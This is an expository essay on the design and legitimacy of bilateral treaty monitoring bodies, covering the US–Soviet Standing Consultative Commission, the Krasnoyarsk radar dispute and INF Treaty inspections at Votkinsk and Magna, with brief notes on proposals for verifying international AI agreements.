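# Joint monitoring bodies in two-party arms control and AI treaties: their design and legitimacy

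## What a joint monitoring body does and how its design can vary

A joint monitoring body is one that two governments create by agreement to help check that each keeps its commitments to the other. Most experience with such bodies comes from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission in 1972 to discuss their first treaties on nuclear missiles and missile defences, and other pairs of states have since created bodies with greater or lesser powers. The idea has recently reached artificial intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the US and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral deal on AI development.

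A state can usually expect only as much access as it grants, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Each state would still prefer to see everything the other side does and show nothing itself.

### Five tasks

People use "verification" loosely for everything a monitoring system does. Edward Ifft, a retired US State Department official and former deputy director of the US agency for on-site inspections, separates monitoring from verification in *Witness for the Prosecution*. He uses "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for the judgment, made at the political level, of whether a party is complying. The work can be divided further into five tasks: gathering data, inspecting, discussing anomalies, judging compliance and responding to a breach.

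Some of the data come from national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and intelligence a state uses to watch the other side from outside its territory. Negotiators have tended not to define the term. UNIDIR explains that the same equipment serves many purposes besides treaties, and the phrase is also a polite name for intelligence in general. The rest of the data come from the watched state, which declares what it has and where, exchanges updated figures at set dates, and sends notifications, which are standard messages about treaty-relevant events such as the movement of a missile.

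An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or joint inspectors to a declared or suspected site under rules in the treaty. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Verification and implementation*, a chapter of an online course, distinguishes between baseline inspections, which establish what is there at the start; routine inspections, which follow a schedule; and challenge inspections, which respond to a suspicion. Hosts protect whatever the treaty does not cover, and may shroud equipment or switch off a computer before the inspectors enter. For AI, Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removal.

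The data and the declarations will eventually disagree. One party may then raise a compliance question, a formal query about conduct by the other that may breach the treaty. The cause can be as minor as a difference in wording between two language versions. In the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, the English text used "debris" where the Russian used "osadki". The words differ slightly in meaning and both texts were authentic. Ifft recalls that this was enough to start arguments about whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

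States guard their independence in judging compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying. That definition fits the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow exactly. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that each state analysed the data itself and reached its own verdict, with no autonomous organisation to settle disputes or enforce anything. Inspectors did not judge compliance either. By Ifft's account, they could record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to keep tempers down in the field and partly because a verdict may need information that inspectors don't have.

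Governments also control the response to a breach, and its usefulness depends on timing. UNIDIR judges a monitoring system by whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to act. So states usually keep their own intelligence, the verdict on a suspected breach, and the response under national control. Their joint work is to exchange data, carry out inspections under common rules, and meet to discuss anomalies.

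### Coordinating and administering

The largest design choice is how much of the monitoring the joint body runs. A consultative commission only coordinates. It consists of government delegations that meet to discuss compliance and settle procedures, and it has no staff or inspectors of its own. An administering agency runs the monitoring itself, with its own staff, budget and inspectors.

Some commissions can amend their treaty, while others have narrower powers. The commission under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, could change the treaty's protocol only if the change did not affect substantive rights and obligations, according to the US State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010). Technical changes can still be important. In 2007 the commission under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range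 missiles and bombers, accepted paint marks and a red box on the canister as enough to distinguish a new Russian multiple-warhead missile from the single-warhead missile it otherwise matched. Podvig and Woolf think the new missile would normally have counted as a violation, but that Washington had apparently decided not to pursue the issue. They conclude that political will matters more than technique in such disputes, based on three cases that they call illustrative, all about Soviet or Russian weapons.

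Agencies also vary in size and powers. The one for Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone is tiny and essentially a clearing house for information. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, by contrast, each have a permanent technical secretariat of international civil servants, an executive body that oversees it and a conference of all member states. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority with broader powers than any of these. It would have been entrusted, as quoted in SIPRI's *Verification*, with "all phases of the development and use of atomic energy", and so would in effect have run the industry as well as monitored it.

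A body's membership affects whether it can decide by vote. It can seat equal delegations, who speak for their governments, or independent members, whom the governments appoint but do not instruct. Two equal delegations must decide by consensus, since neither can outvote the other, and they can deadlock when relations are bad. A vote can settle a disagreement only if the body includes independent members or a third state.

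Some commissions meet regularly and others only when a party asks. START's commission had to hold its sessions however few questions were on the agenda. Inspectorates vary in a similar way. Some treaties provide for full-time inspectors who are kept ready, while others rely on a list of people who can be called up at short notice, some of whom turn out to be unavailable.

The seat is the place where a body meets or has its offices, which may be in one party's territory, both territories or a third country. New START's parties, for example, signed an agreement on sharing missile-test data in Geneva in February 2012 (the U.S. Department of Defense publishes the text). A seat in one party's territory gives that party control over visas and, when relations are bad, over whether the body can meet at all. A seat in a third country removes that control but doesn't improve access to the sites.

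The last feature that varies is the confidentiality rule, set by treaty or procedure, which governs what the body may publish and whose consent that needs. Under START's rule, as reproduced on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, the commission's work was confidential unless the commission agreed otherwise, but the documents recording its agreements were open unless it agreed otherwise. It issued more than a hundred agreements and joint statements on those terms, so outsiders could read many of the settlements but almost none of the arguments behind them. The 2012 Geneva agreement has the same effect on a small scale, because it refers any unresolved question back to New START's commission.

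### The twelfth building

A hypothetical case shows how these choices work in practice. States A and B have agreed to limit their mobile missiles. A has declared a missile base and provided a site plan showing eleven buildings. Later, a twelfth building appears that is long enough to hold a launcher.

Suppose first that the treaty has a consultative commission. B's satellite analysts see the building, but the commission does not learn of it until B's government decides to raise the matter. Raising it is difficult because A could learn from a sharp photograph how good B's satellites are, but could respond to a vague question by saying it does not understand what B means. B's delegation raises its compliance question at the next session. A's delegation consults its government and later replies that the building is a vehicle workshop and that someone forgot to update the plan.

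If the treaty allows inspections, B's own inspectors may now visit, escorted by A's officers. They might report that one bay was under a shroud and record this as an ambiguity. The two delegations can agree on a remedy, for instance that A will amend the plan and open the workshop's roof to B's satellites on request. (START required something similar for missile silos.) But B's leaders decide whether A has broken the treaty, and A's leaders decide what happens to the building. If the two sides cannot agree, the commission can do nothing more, and B must choose its own response, which may include leaving the treaty.

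An administering agency can make the observation itself. Its inspectors count twelve buildings on a routine visit, or its analysts notice the extra roof on a commercial satellite image. B can then rely on the agency's finding without exposing its own satellites. B may also have seen the roof a month earlier and tipped off the agency. Ifft favours such tips but concedes that they carry less weight when the source stays hidden. UNIDIR cautions that an agency that relies on one country's intelligence puts its impartiality at risk.

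In this design, the secretariat questions the parties. For example, an official writes to party A about an apparent clerical error, and A replies to the official. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the head of the agency raises the issue with A or brings it to the governing board, which considers a challenge inspection. Large treaties use two voting rules for these inspections. Under a "green light" rule, an inspection needs the board's approval, while under a "red light" rule, it goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it. If A and party B hold equal votes on the board, A can block every inspection under the green light rule, but B can force one under the red light rule.

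A vote on non-compliance can tie in the same way. Unless the board has independent members who can break the tie, the agency can establish what is in the building but cannot formally find that A is in breach. Even after a clear finding, governments decide how to respond. Multilateral agencies can suspend a member's benefits or refer a case to the United Nations, where a permanent member of the Security Council may veto any action. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council and the General Assembly in 2003, and neither had acted when Ifft wrote about two years later.

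### Legitimacy and its three audiences

A monitoring body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to do its job, which might rest on a valid mandate or fair procedures. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people believe it has that right, which opinion surveys can measure. A body can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. UNIDIR warns that a state in breach of a treaty may use the monitoring system to claim a "clean bill of health", in which case people trust a result that does not deserve it. A careful and properly mandated commission may also find that outsiders do not believe what it announces.

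It therefore matters who needs to be convinced. The first audience is the two governments, which have seats on the body, can exchange classified information there, and generally want privacy because it lets delegates speak frankly. Ifft, who was well placed to know, judges that the secret US–Soviet and US–Russian commissions have generally been effective, but their secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check his judgment.

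Legislatures and publics have to rely on documents. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a US president who submits a treaty to the Senate must include a formal assessment, signed by the Secretary of State, of how well the government can verify it. The State Department also sends Congress a compliance report each year, in classified and unclassified versions.

Affected populations, such as villagers beside a missile base or workers at an inspected factory, live with the monitoring or the danger it addresses but have no seat on the body. A commission that works in private gives them no information. Non-governmental organisations sometimes provide some, and they can publish at once, but they depend almost entirely on open sources and may get things wrong.

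Handling a dispute in a way that satisfies one audience can lose the trust of another. If the twelfth building stays a private matter, A can admit a clerical error without embarrassment, but B's legislators learn only that the matter is closed. If B publishes its photograph, the legislators can see the evidence for themselves, but A has to back down in public and learns something about B's satellites. Publicity can also rush judgments about compliance. During the Cold War, Ifft writes, media uproar sometimes pushed governments into announcing them before anyone had analysed the data properly. If the building turns out to hold toxic rocket fuel and no launcher, both governments will be content because the treaty doesn't cover fuel, but the villagers would see it differently if they knew.

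*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checking. One is interviews with AI companies' staff, perhaps with improved lie detection, which the paper acknowledges is open to abuse. These interviews might greatly reassure a rival government but not the engineers being questioned. The paper also calls for guardrails on the whole system, such as a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement action.

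Some joint monitoring bodies are strictly bilateral, while others add members to a two-state core. START's commission grew from two parties to five after the Soviet Union broke up, but it kept recording its agreements only in English and Russian. Two treaty bodies in Northern Ireland were based on agreements between the British and Irish governments but had members from other countries. Scher and Thiergart think limits on dangerous AI would have to be global, but they frame their problem around the United States and China.

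For all of these bodies, the same four questions bring out the differences:

1. Does the body coordinate two governments, or does it administer something itself?
2. Where does it sit?
3. What does the public get to see?
4. Who trusted it, and why?

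## The Standing Consultative Commission, 1972–2002: a private forum for two governments

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive ones. Neither side could check compliance on the ground, so each would watch the other with its national technical means, and both expected to have questions about what they saw. In the first weeks of the talks, late in 1969, the US delegation had proposed a permanent body to deal with such questions, and the Soviet delegation had agreed.

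### The founding texts

That body was the Standing Consultative Commission. Its founding texts appear in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the transcript of a secret hearing that the committee published six weeks later with some passages cut. Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the parties would use the commission to:

- (a) consider questions about compliance, and related situations that might be ambiguous;
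- (b) provide, voluntarily, whatever information either thought necessary to give confidence in compliance;
- (c) consider unintended interference with national technical means;
- (d) consider changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty;
- (e) agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems;
- (f) consider proposals to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
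- (g) consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

Five of the seven clauses obliged the parties only to consider something, and only clause (e) called for an agreement. None let the commission investigate, establish facts or rule on a breach, and clause (b) gave neither side a right to information. The mention of ambiguous situations in clause (a) mattered in practice because it let a government ask about a puzzling building without alleging a violation.

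Article VI of the Interim Agreement gave the commission the same role for offensive weapons. A memorandum of 21 December 1972 formally set up the commission, confirmed both roles and extended its work to a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each government would appoint a commissioner and a deputy, with as much staff as it thought necessary. The commission would hold at least two sessions a year, and either commissioner could ask for an extra one. It was based in Geneva, but the commissioners could agree to meet elsewhere.

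The regulations followed on 30 May 1973. The commissioners took turns presiding, could write to each other between sessions, and could bring any advisers they wanted. Each side paid its own costs. Paragraph 8 required the proceedings to be "conducted in private" and allowed the commission to publish them only "with the express consent of both Commissioners".

The commission consisted of two delegations working under nine paragraphs of rules, with no joint secretariat. Their meetings in Geneva generally alternated between the Soviet mission and an annex of the US mission. Journalists usually learned only when a session opened and closed and the date and place of each meeting.

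### How a question reached Geneva

The commissioners had little freedom. Their first task was to agree how each side would dismantle surplus or replaced weapons. The US commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missile and space programmes, but he had no instructions when the third session opened on 2 April 1974. In two memos filed with the National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission, Geneva, April 2, 1974* (1974), Henry Kissinger's aides pressed him to sign instructions. They wrote that the Soviet side was ready to talk and that the delay was "something of an embarrassment". They also wanted the procedures finished in time for the coming summit.

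Kissinger's instructions, issued on 18 April, listed what Graybeal should try hardest to obtain, such as the destruction of the upper works of old missile silos, and what he could give up. He could drop a proposal for sinking old submarines in international waters if the Soviets refused to give notice of it. On several other points he was to press for some weeks and then ask Washington again. He was not to bring up publishing the procedures, and the White House had to clear every substantive statement about the commission's work.

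His Soviet counterpart, General G. I. Ustinov, was also waiting for orders. The minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) describe how the session ended. At 10:30 p.m. on 18 June, Ustinov's deputy telephoned Graybeal to say that word had come from Moscow. Half an hour later, at the Soviet mission, Ustinov read out his government's wording on which shipyards could dismantle replaced submarines. Graybeal asked to insert the words "or destruction" and noted for the record that the US Atlantic coast included the Gulf coast. The delegations typed the texts, met again at 1:45 a.m. and initialled them. To avoid speculation, they agreed to tell their press officers that they had met for one hour on the 18th and two on the 19th, without giving the time of day. Ustinov then offered champagne. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed the procedures in Moscow on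 3 July.

Compliance questions took much the same route from early 1975, when the United States asked for a special session to raise its first ones. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) dates the session from 28 January to 13 February. In Washington, intelligence analysts first compared what they had seen with the text of the agreements. If something looked wrong, an interagency group reviewed the evidence and set out the options, and the president decided whether to raise it. Robert Buchheim, who ran the US delegation from 1977, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that neither he nor his colleagues on the commission made those decisions. There were no formal criteria, but he thought common sense ruled out questions that were trivial, would expose intelligence sources, or would take more intelligence work than they were worth.

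A senior intelligence officer sat on the US delegation to advise on wording that would protect sources. The commissioners usually told each other in advance what subject they would raise. They discussed some of the most sensitive subjects with only their deputies and executive secretaries present, but still exchanged formal statements. The US delegation sent Soviet complaints to Washington by priority cable the same day. Graybeal gathered from his Soviet counterpart that US complaints also went to the top in Moscow, which he took to mean the Politburo and Leonid Brezhnev.

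The SA-5 radar case shows how a compliance question moved through the commission from start to finish. The SA-5 was a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, and the ABM Treaty prohibited testing such systems against ballistic missiles. In 1973 and 1974 US intelligence saw signs that an SA-5 radar had tracked ballistic missiles in flight. This could have been the start of an illegal upgrade, or a permitted use of the radar to take measurements on the test range. Graybeal said that Washington had good reasons for delaying the question, chiefly to get its facts straight. When the US delegation did raise it, the Soviet side replied that it had tested no air-defence radar in that way and that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety or measurement. The United States had made the same exception in its own statement of April 1972. Soon after this exchange, the activity stopped.

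Neither side had to concede anything. The timing suggests that the complaint had an effect, though the Soviets might also have finished their tests.

### Complaints from both capitals

By mid-1979 the United States had raised eight compliance questions and the Soviet Union six. The commission spent a small fraction of its time on these questions and most of it on implementing the agreements.

The clearest Soviet breach concerned old missile launchers. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union have more than 740 modern launchers on submarines only if it scrapped an older launcher for each extra one. Under the 1974 procedures, it had to finish scrapping a land-based launcher within four months of the new submarine's first sea trials. In early 1976 it missed the deadline on 41 launchers. The US government had decided to raise the matter, but the Soviet delegation admitted this first. It predicted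 that the work would be complete by 1 June and accepted a US demand to start no more sea trials of such submarines until then.

Graybeal called this the only Soviet violation he knew of. He thought it broke the procedures but not the limit itself, because he did not believe the Soviets ever had too many working launchers. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures wasn't also a technical breach of the agreement they implemented, Raymond McCrory of the CIA replied that he was not a lawyer.

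The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson had given a different account a few days before the hearing. Citing CIA documents, he wrote that the Soviets had declared the work finished in June when it went on until October. According to the State Department's public summary of July 1979, the Soviets met the June date. Graybeal told the senators only that they "eventually" got back on schedule, and the published transcript, which has cuts, does not settle whether they finished in June.

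The Soviet Union's most serious complaint was about shelters over American missile silos. The United States had long covered its Minuteman silos during building work, and in 1973 it began to use much larger prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve stood over silos at any time, for up to four weeks each. The Soviet delegation argued that this was deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement prohibited. The Americans answered that the shelters kept the weather out. In 1977, after both sides had confirmed that neither should hide silos from the other's satellites, the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviets said they still could not see properly. The Americans replied that they had done enough, but in May 1979 they gave up the shelters to settle a related dispute in the talks on a second treaty, SALT II. The commission had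 brought about a partial remedy, and the SALT II negotiators, who had more to trade, achieved the rest.

Soviet officials seem to have raised some other questions to balance the American ones. Buchheim said that if Soviet activities became too prominent on the agenda, the Soviet side would find something for the Americans to defend. One such question concerned 177 old US missile launchers, out of use since 1966, some of which the government had sold. The US delegation supplied information on their condition and had photographs taken. Graybeal thought Soviet officials could have walked up to the silos and looked. Buchheim added that they would never accept that as proof, because the agreements provided for verification by national technical means.

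The commission had more trouble with a question the agreements had left open. The Interim Agreement stopped either side from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators could not agree on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of the talks, the US delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviet delegation rejected. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a missile that was heavy by the American definition but allowed by the agreed text. The United States complained in early 1975. The commission discussed the missile and then left the question to the SALT II negotiators, who wrote a definition that both sides accepted.

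In a written answer for the committee, Buchheim claimed that in every case the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed the concern. He wrote this while his government was asking the Senate to approve SALT II, and outsiders could check little of it. But the record does support the more modest claim that the commission could deal with activities that a government could change easily and without saying why.

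### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 a US satellite detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that work had been going on for several years and attributed the late discovery to cloud and long winter nights. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help to direct a nationwide missile defence. It made exceptions for radars that tracked objects in space or helped to verify agreements. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed north-east across Siberia, so it was legal only if it served one of those purposes.

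The two commissioners argued about this. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985), a Washington Times article, described their exchange using a leaked secret US government report. General Richard Ellis, then the US commissioner, told Viktor Starodubov that the radar broke the treaty and asked for construction to stop until the dispute was resolved. Starodubov called the charge "groundless" and refused. He said the radar would track spacecraft, including the launch and landing of manned ones. Ellis answered that it faced the wrong way for that, resembled radars that the Soviet side had itself identified as early-warning radars, and filled an obvious gap in their coverage. The leaked report gives only the American version, but the Soviet government later admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

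The dispute did not stay private for long. Hamm's *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a newspaper column of 27 July 1983 headed "New Soviet Radar Violates SALT Pact". In January 1984 the White House (1984) sent Congress a report on Soviet breaches of several agreements, with a public fact sheet. The White House called the radar "almost certainly" a violation and complained that the Soviets had not met US concerns raised in the commission and through diplomatic messages. A year later the White House (1985) dropped the word "almost" and told Congress that it still had no satisfactory explanation.

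The dispute then moved beyond the commission to political leaders and a separate group of experts. According to Asia Times, the dispute stalled a review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988, and Mikhail Gorbachev then offered to turn the radar into an international centre for space research. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, presented the Soviet proposals to the US side in person (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation*). The experts met in Geneva on 31 October. The Americans came to hear the Soviet proposals and get full technical information, and reserved the right to take proportionate countermeasures (State Department, *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, 1988). Secretary of State George Shultz had also discussed possible bargains with Shevardnadze. In the most plausible one, according to *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a State Department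 memo to Shultz, Moscow would dismantle the radar and salvage part of its investment, and both governments would issue a statement on the treaty.

Construction stopped that October. The United States still would not conclude a treaty on strategic weapons without the radar's complete destruction. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

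The commission had given Washington a place to make its charge and test the Soviet explanation in technical detail. It could not send inspectors to the building, whose purpose was in dispute, or order the work to stop. The remedy was also much harder than in the SA-5 case. Soviet engineers could stop using a test radar without outsiders noticing, but this one was 479 feet long, and correcting the breach meant demolishing it in view of American satellites.

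Publicity may have made that harder. An unnamed ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to get an admission and the Soviets just as determined not to give one. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, believed negotiators could resolve the dispute in several ways and pointed to Soviet offers. It is hard to know whether a quieter approach would have worked, since the press had the story within weeks of the discovery. Starodubov's flat denial in the commission is some evidence that it would not have.

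### The quarrel over privacy

Buchheim and Graybeal defended the confidentiality rule to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 on practical grounds. Delegates could be blunt in private. Buchheim said that even the word "cheating" came up in the sessions, and that the Soviets tolerated it there but would not take it "out in the street". Graybeal valued the chance to clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that the agreements were failing. He also wanted to keep the Soviets uncertain about what US intelligence could see.

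He did not think the rule should cover everything forever, and he suggested reconsidering whether to publish the results once a discussion was over. He also read the rule less strictly than its wording suggests. He said the US side had made clear, while the regulations were being negotiated, that neither commissioner could veto a US government decision to publish. The Soviets took a stricter view. In March 1978 they objected to a paper on compliance that the US government had published the month before, and they counted the privacy of the proceedings among their own compliance questions.

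Congress was better informed than the public, though only on some matters. Six committees received a record of every understanding the commission reached. The Senate committee received the July 1974 dismantling procedures that August, for example, but they were still secret from the public in 1979, at Soviet request. In July 1979 the executive gave the committee a top-secret account of each question either side had raised, and released a shorter public version. The committees did not receive the minutes of the working group that chose which questions to raise. Senator John Glenn thought this was the important gap, because he feared that an administration that had campaigned hard for SALT II would be slow to report violations. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unanswered question would fester and undermine the agreement.

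Muskie complained that the public heard specific accusations of Soviet cheating and got in reply a general assurance that the commission had resolved everything. He thought people were more likely to believe the accusations. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had made such accusations in a Reader's Digest article that, by one senator's account, reached 25 million copies. Graybeal believed that Laird had stretched the facts, but the evidence that might have shown this was largely secret.

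The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little patience with the commission. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities", but that the problem was violations. He accused the Carter administration of resolving its concerns by accepting what the Soviets had done, and Paul Nitze, the chief arms control adviser, supported him. The newspaper found considerable support in the administration for scrapping the commission. Hamm wanted the government to document and publicise Soviet violations. In December 1983 an advisory panel sent Reagan a report alleging "material breaches" of half of 26 agreements, but according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, the White House released a summary only later, under pressure from conservative senators.

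The two camps were partly applying different standards. The commissioners judged Soviet conduct by the text both sides had signed, while many senators judged it by what their own government had told them the text meant. Graybeal recalled a question on Capitol Hill about the SS-19: if it was not a technical violation, surely it violated the agreement as presented to Congress? By that standard the commission had let violations pass, since nobody could hold the Soviet Union to a definition it had refused.

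Defenders of the commission replied that the new administration had neglected it. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that before Reagan the Soviets had either explained or stopped the practices that the United States challenged, though it added that they had recently moved closer to the limits of what was allowed. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that the commission's role was "heavily downplayed" from 1981 to 1985 and that public allegations of cheating made useful talks harder. But the administration kept using the commission. Ellis raised the radar there in 1983, and a 1986 presidential directive, the White House's *Standing Consultative Commission*, set out how the US delegation should work. The administration seems to have kept raising questions in the commission after it stopped expecting answers. At least one of the charges had support beyond the right. Thomas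 Longstreth of the Arms Control Association, a group that supports arms control, told Time that the radar was a real issue.

Congress meanwhile received much more written information. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, listed earlier reports from January 1984 and February and December 1985, and promised classified briefings to accompany the new one. These reports gave the American case in detail, but they contained only one party's judgments. The commission published no account of the exchanges, and US allies had no special access to them. In March 1986, a British minister told the House of Commons that the siting of the radar raised serious questions, but that Britain did not take part in the commission and its proceedings were confidential (Hansard, 1986).

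### New members and the end of the treaty

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the commission without one of its two parties. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine joined the United States in Geneva to work out who would inherit the ABM Treaty and which defences against shorter-range missiles it allowed. *Standing Consultative Commission Session Ends* (1996), a June announcement, describes the commission's 52nd session. All five states reached preliminary agreement on the succession and on a rule for slower interceptors. After the other three delegations had left Geneva, the United States and Russia agreed on two more documents, including new regulations for the commission. They hoped the three would join them later.

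The five signed the package in New York on 26 September 1997. The new regulations, summarised in the State Department's *Fact Sheet on Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* (1997), would keep the commission's two sessions a year and have it decide by consensus. A "silent consent" procedure would let it approve agreements when a party could not attend. The regulations could enter into force only together with the memorandum on succession, and neither did. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, and the treaty and its commission ended in June 2002.

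## The INF Treaty: inspectors resident in Votkinsk and Magna

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, while their governments were still arguing about the Krasnoyarsk radar. The treaty let each side station inspectors outside the other's missile factories for up to thirteen years. It banned all land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It entered into force on 1 June 1988 and gave both sides three years to destroy their stocks. By mid-May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from the other side watching.

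### National inspectors and a joint commission

Under the treaty, each government sent its own inspectors to the other's sites, and the host government escorted them. The treaty did not create an administering agency. In January 1988 the United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency, part of the Defense Department, to carry out American inspections and escort Soviet inspectors. Its first director was General Roland Lajoie. The agency's official history, Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), is detailed but written mostly from the American perspective.

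The joint body was the Special Verification Commission, which began meeting in Geneva in June 1988. Harahan writes that its tasks were to resolve questions about compliance and to agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". Much of its early work dealt with practical problems at the sites. Inspectors and their hosts reported these to their own governments, which passed them to their delegations in Geneva. On 21 December 1989 the two ambassadors, Steven Steiner and Mikhail Strel'tsov, signed a long Memorandum of Agreement that settled many of the problems. It covered the equipment inspectors could install, their patrol routes, their radios and their visits to their embassies. As under SALT I, each government still judged the other's compliance for itself.

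Other countries were also involved because both superpowers had stationed missiles on their allies' territory. *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, a scholarly chapter, explains that the United States and the Soviet Union alone were legally responsible, but inspections in third countries needed those countries' consent. Several European states also destroyed their own shorter-range missiles, but INF inspectors did not verify this.

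The inspectors made five kinds of visit. After the baseline inspections, elimination inspections confirmed the destruction of missiles, and closeout inspections confirmed that a site had ended its INF activity. Each side could also inspect a limited number of declared sites at short notice. The fifth kind was continuous monitoring of one plant on each side. The agency's status report, *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), gives these totals up to June 1994:

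| Type of inspection | By the United States | By the Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 |
| Short notice | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

The Americans made more visits mainly because the Soviet Union had more missiles and more sites. The short-notice figures show that both sides used their full treaty allowance of 20 visits a year for the first three years and 15 a year for the next three. The other figures are less exact. Excluding continuous monitoring inspections, the table adds up to 459 American and 275 Soviet or Russian inspections, but the report's text gives 452 and 270. Harahan's history also counts 31 Soviet baseline inspections, where the table has 34. The report also does not explain what it counted as one inspection at a plant where inspectors were always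 present.

### Outside the factory gates

Continuous monitoring addressed an American fear that the Soviets could hide a banned missile in a canister meant for a legal one. The treaty banned the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. Workers at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow by Harahan's account, had assembled the SS-20 and were still assembling the SS-25. The two missiles had physically similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. One useful difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

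Under the treaty, up to 30 American inspectors could live at Votkinsk and watch the plant day and night for up to thirteen years. They could patrol its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and check any road vehicle or railcar that came out, but they could not go inside the plant. If a railcar was large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, they could measure it and use an imaging machine to find the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened. Because the Soviets did not know which canisters the Americans would choose, any attempt to smuggle out an SS-20 carried some risk of discovery.

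Inspectors faced the same problem at old SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25. The Americans measured the neutrons coming from a closed canister, since the SS-20's three warheads give off a different pattern from the SS-25's one. They compared the result with benchmark readings they had taken from both missiles in the summer of 1989. If it differed from the benchmark by more than 50 per cent, the Soviets had to open the canister. Even if every reading was normal, the inspectors could choose one canister to look inside.

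The United States had no plant that matched Votkinsk, but it accepted monitoring at Magna, Utah, for reciprocity. Hercules Plant No. 1 had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until June 1987. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors could watch its exits and patrol a two-mile fence around the 185-acre site. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week, according to Harahan, and a special road led the largest ones past the inspectors. The inspectors used a tape and a rod to check whether the cargo was as big as a Pershing II first stage. The limits were initially 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, but the 1989 memorandum reduced the length to 3.25 metres.

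Both sides had the right to use similar equipment, but the Americans used more of it. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 television cameras at Votkinsk and four at Magna. The Americans measured vehicles with an infrared scanner linked to a computer, while the Soviets used a striped pole. The Soviets also decided not to install an X-ray machine, perhaps because the Americans were no longer making a permitted missile that looked like a banned one.

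The first teams reached both sites on 2 July 1988. Private contractors from the Hughes Technical Services Company, commanded by a few military officers, filled up to 23 of the 30 American places at Votkinsk. Their work was repetitive. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse with the American team whose 1992 letter Harahan reprints, worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, watching what left the plant. The inspectors recorded their measurements on agreed forms and compiled a monthly report in two originals, one for each government.

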